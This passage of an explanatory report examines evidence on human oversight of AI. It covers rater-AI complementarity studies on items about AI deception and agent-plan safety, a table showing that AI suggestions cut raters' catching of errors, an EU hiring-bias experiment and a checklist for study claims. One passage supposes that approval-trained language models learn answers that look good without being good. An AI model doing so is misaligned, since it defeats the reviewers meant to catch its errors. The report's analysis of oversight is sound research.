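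The researchers also chose the confidence cut-off using the same sentences on which they measured accuracy, so 89.3% is probably slightly too high. The success with Gemini's sentences did not carry over reliably to other supervision tasks. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up that shares a lead researcher, tried similar methods on 3,957 items from eight datasets. Some items were about whether an AI was being deceptive, and others were about whether an AI agent's plan was safe. The majority vote of three raters was right 62.5% of the time and the AI 65.3%. They made different mistakes, so someone who always knew which answer to use would have been right 78.0% of the time. But the team's rules for choosing between them were, on average, 0.3 percentage points less accurate than the better of the two alone.

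Shi and colleagues also tested ways of helping the raters. In one, raters saw up to three possible answers from the AI in random order, each with a short rationale. The results below are for the majority vote, and the published figures imply the ones in the first row:

| | Without help | With the AI's suggestions |
|---|---|---|
| Right when the AI was right | 76% | 84% |
| Right when the AI was wrong | 37% | 21% |
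| Right overall | 62.5% | 61.7% |

Overall accuracy hardly changed, but the raters corrected far fewer of the AI's errors. If the results are reweighted as though the AI had been right on 90% of items, with the effects unchanged, the suggestions raise overall accuracy by about 5 points. A company that looked only at accuracy would call that a success, although its raters would catch about a fifth of the AI's errors instead of more than a third. These were not randomised comparisons, so other differences between the conditions may have contributed.

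*The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2025) reports a European Commission experiment in which 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany made hiring and lending decisions with an AI's recommendations. Some worked with an AI designed to be fair and others with one that discriminated. Both groups followed the recommendations equally often, and human oversight did not prevent the discrimination. The fair AI reduced gender bias but not nationality bias. The EU Policy Lab (2025), the Commission unit behind the study, concludes that human oversight alone is not enough.

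That conclusion fits the evidence for people who review one decision at a time. But discrimination is often invisible in a single decision. If an AI recommends the man in 80 out of 100 pairs of equally qualified men and women, that is strong evidence of bias, but a reviewer who sees only one pair would notice nothing unusual. The experiment is therefore weaker evidence about auditors who check an AI's record as a whole.

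There is a good case for treating all these experiments, including the medical ones, as evidence about human oversight. A radiologist who reviews an AI's finding and a rater who reviews a chatbot's answer both have to decide, with limited time, whether the AI is right this time. Radiologists, pathologists and online raters have all accepted wrong answers from an AI, so the problem is unlikely to be limited to medical images. A regulator who disregards this evidence has to assume that human review works, and that assumption has less support.

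Results may not carry over to other settings, partly because of how researchers choose their items. Shi and colleagues looked for datasets in which at least 90% of the reference answers were correct and the AI they used for screening scored below 70%. But supervisors may be needed most where nobody knows the right answer, or where an AI makes one serious error in thousands of actions. A short session full of errors can't show how well people stay alert for months when errors are rare. A language model trained on people's approval may also learn to give answers that look good without being good, so its errors could be harder to catch than those of an X-ray classifier, which isn't trained to persuade the radiologist.

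Other differences favour the supervisors. They may be able to run a program before approving it, consult a colleague, use a second AI or switch the system off, while most participants could only accept or change an answer. The experiments could therefore make human oversight look either better or worse than it is.

On balance, these experiments are better at showing what can go wrong than how often it will. They do show that having a person review the AI's work doesn't guarantee that errors will be caught. An organisation that depends on human review should test its reviewers by planting known errors among the AI's real outputs and counting how many they catch. It should repeat the test when the AI changes, because a new model makes different errors and the reviewers may trust it more.

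### A checklist for claims that go beyond their study

- **Baseline:** Did people with the AI do better than people alone, or also better than the AI alone? A stronger AI can reverse the second result without reversing the first.
- **People:** How do the new users differ from the participants, and is there evidence that the difference matters?
- **Cases:** Did the study report effects separately for the kinds of case whose shares will change, and did it include every important kind?
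- **AI:** Is it the same version, and has anyone tested it on cases from the new setting?
- **Working conditions:** Did participants face the stakes, time pressure and case mix of the real job?
- **Duration:** How long did people use the AI, and did anyone test them without it afterwards?
- **Task:** Is there one answer that researchers can check? If not, who graded the decisions, and could good writing have swayed them?
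- **Oversight:** If the claim is that people will catch the AI's errors, what share did they catch?
- **Confirmation:** Has anyone tested the forecast in the new setting, or does it still rest on the assumption that people will respond in the same way?
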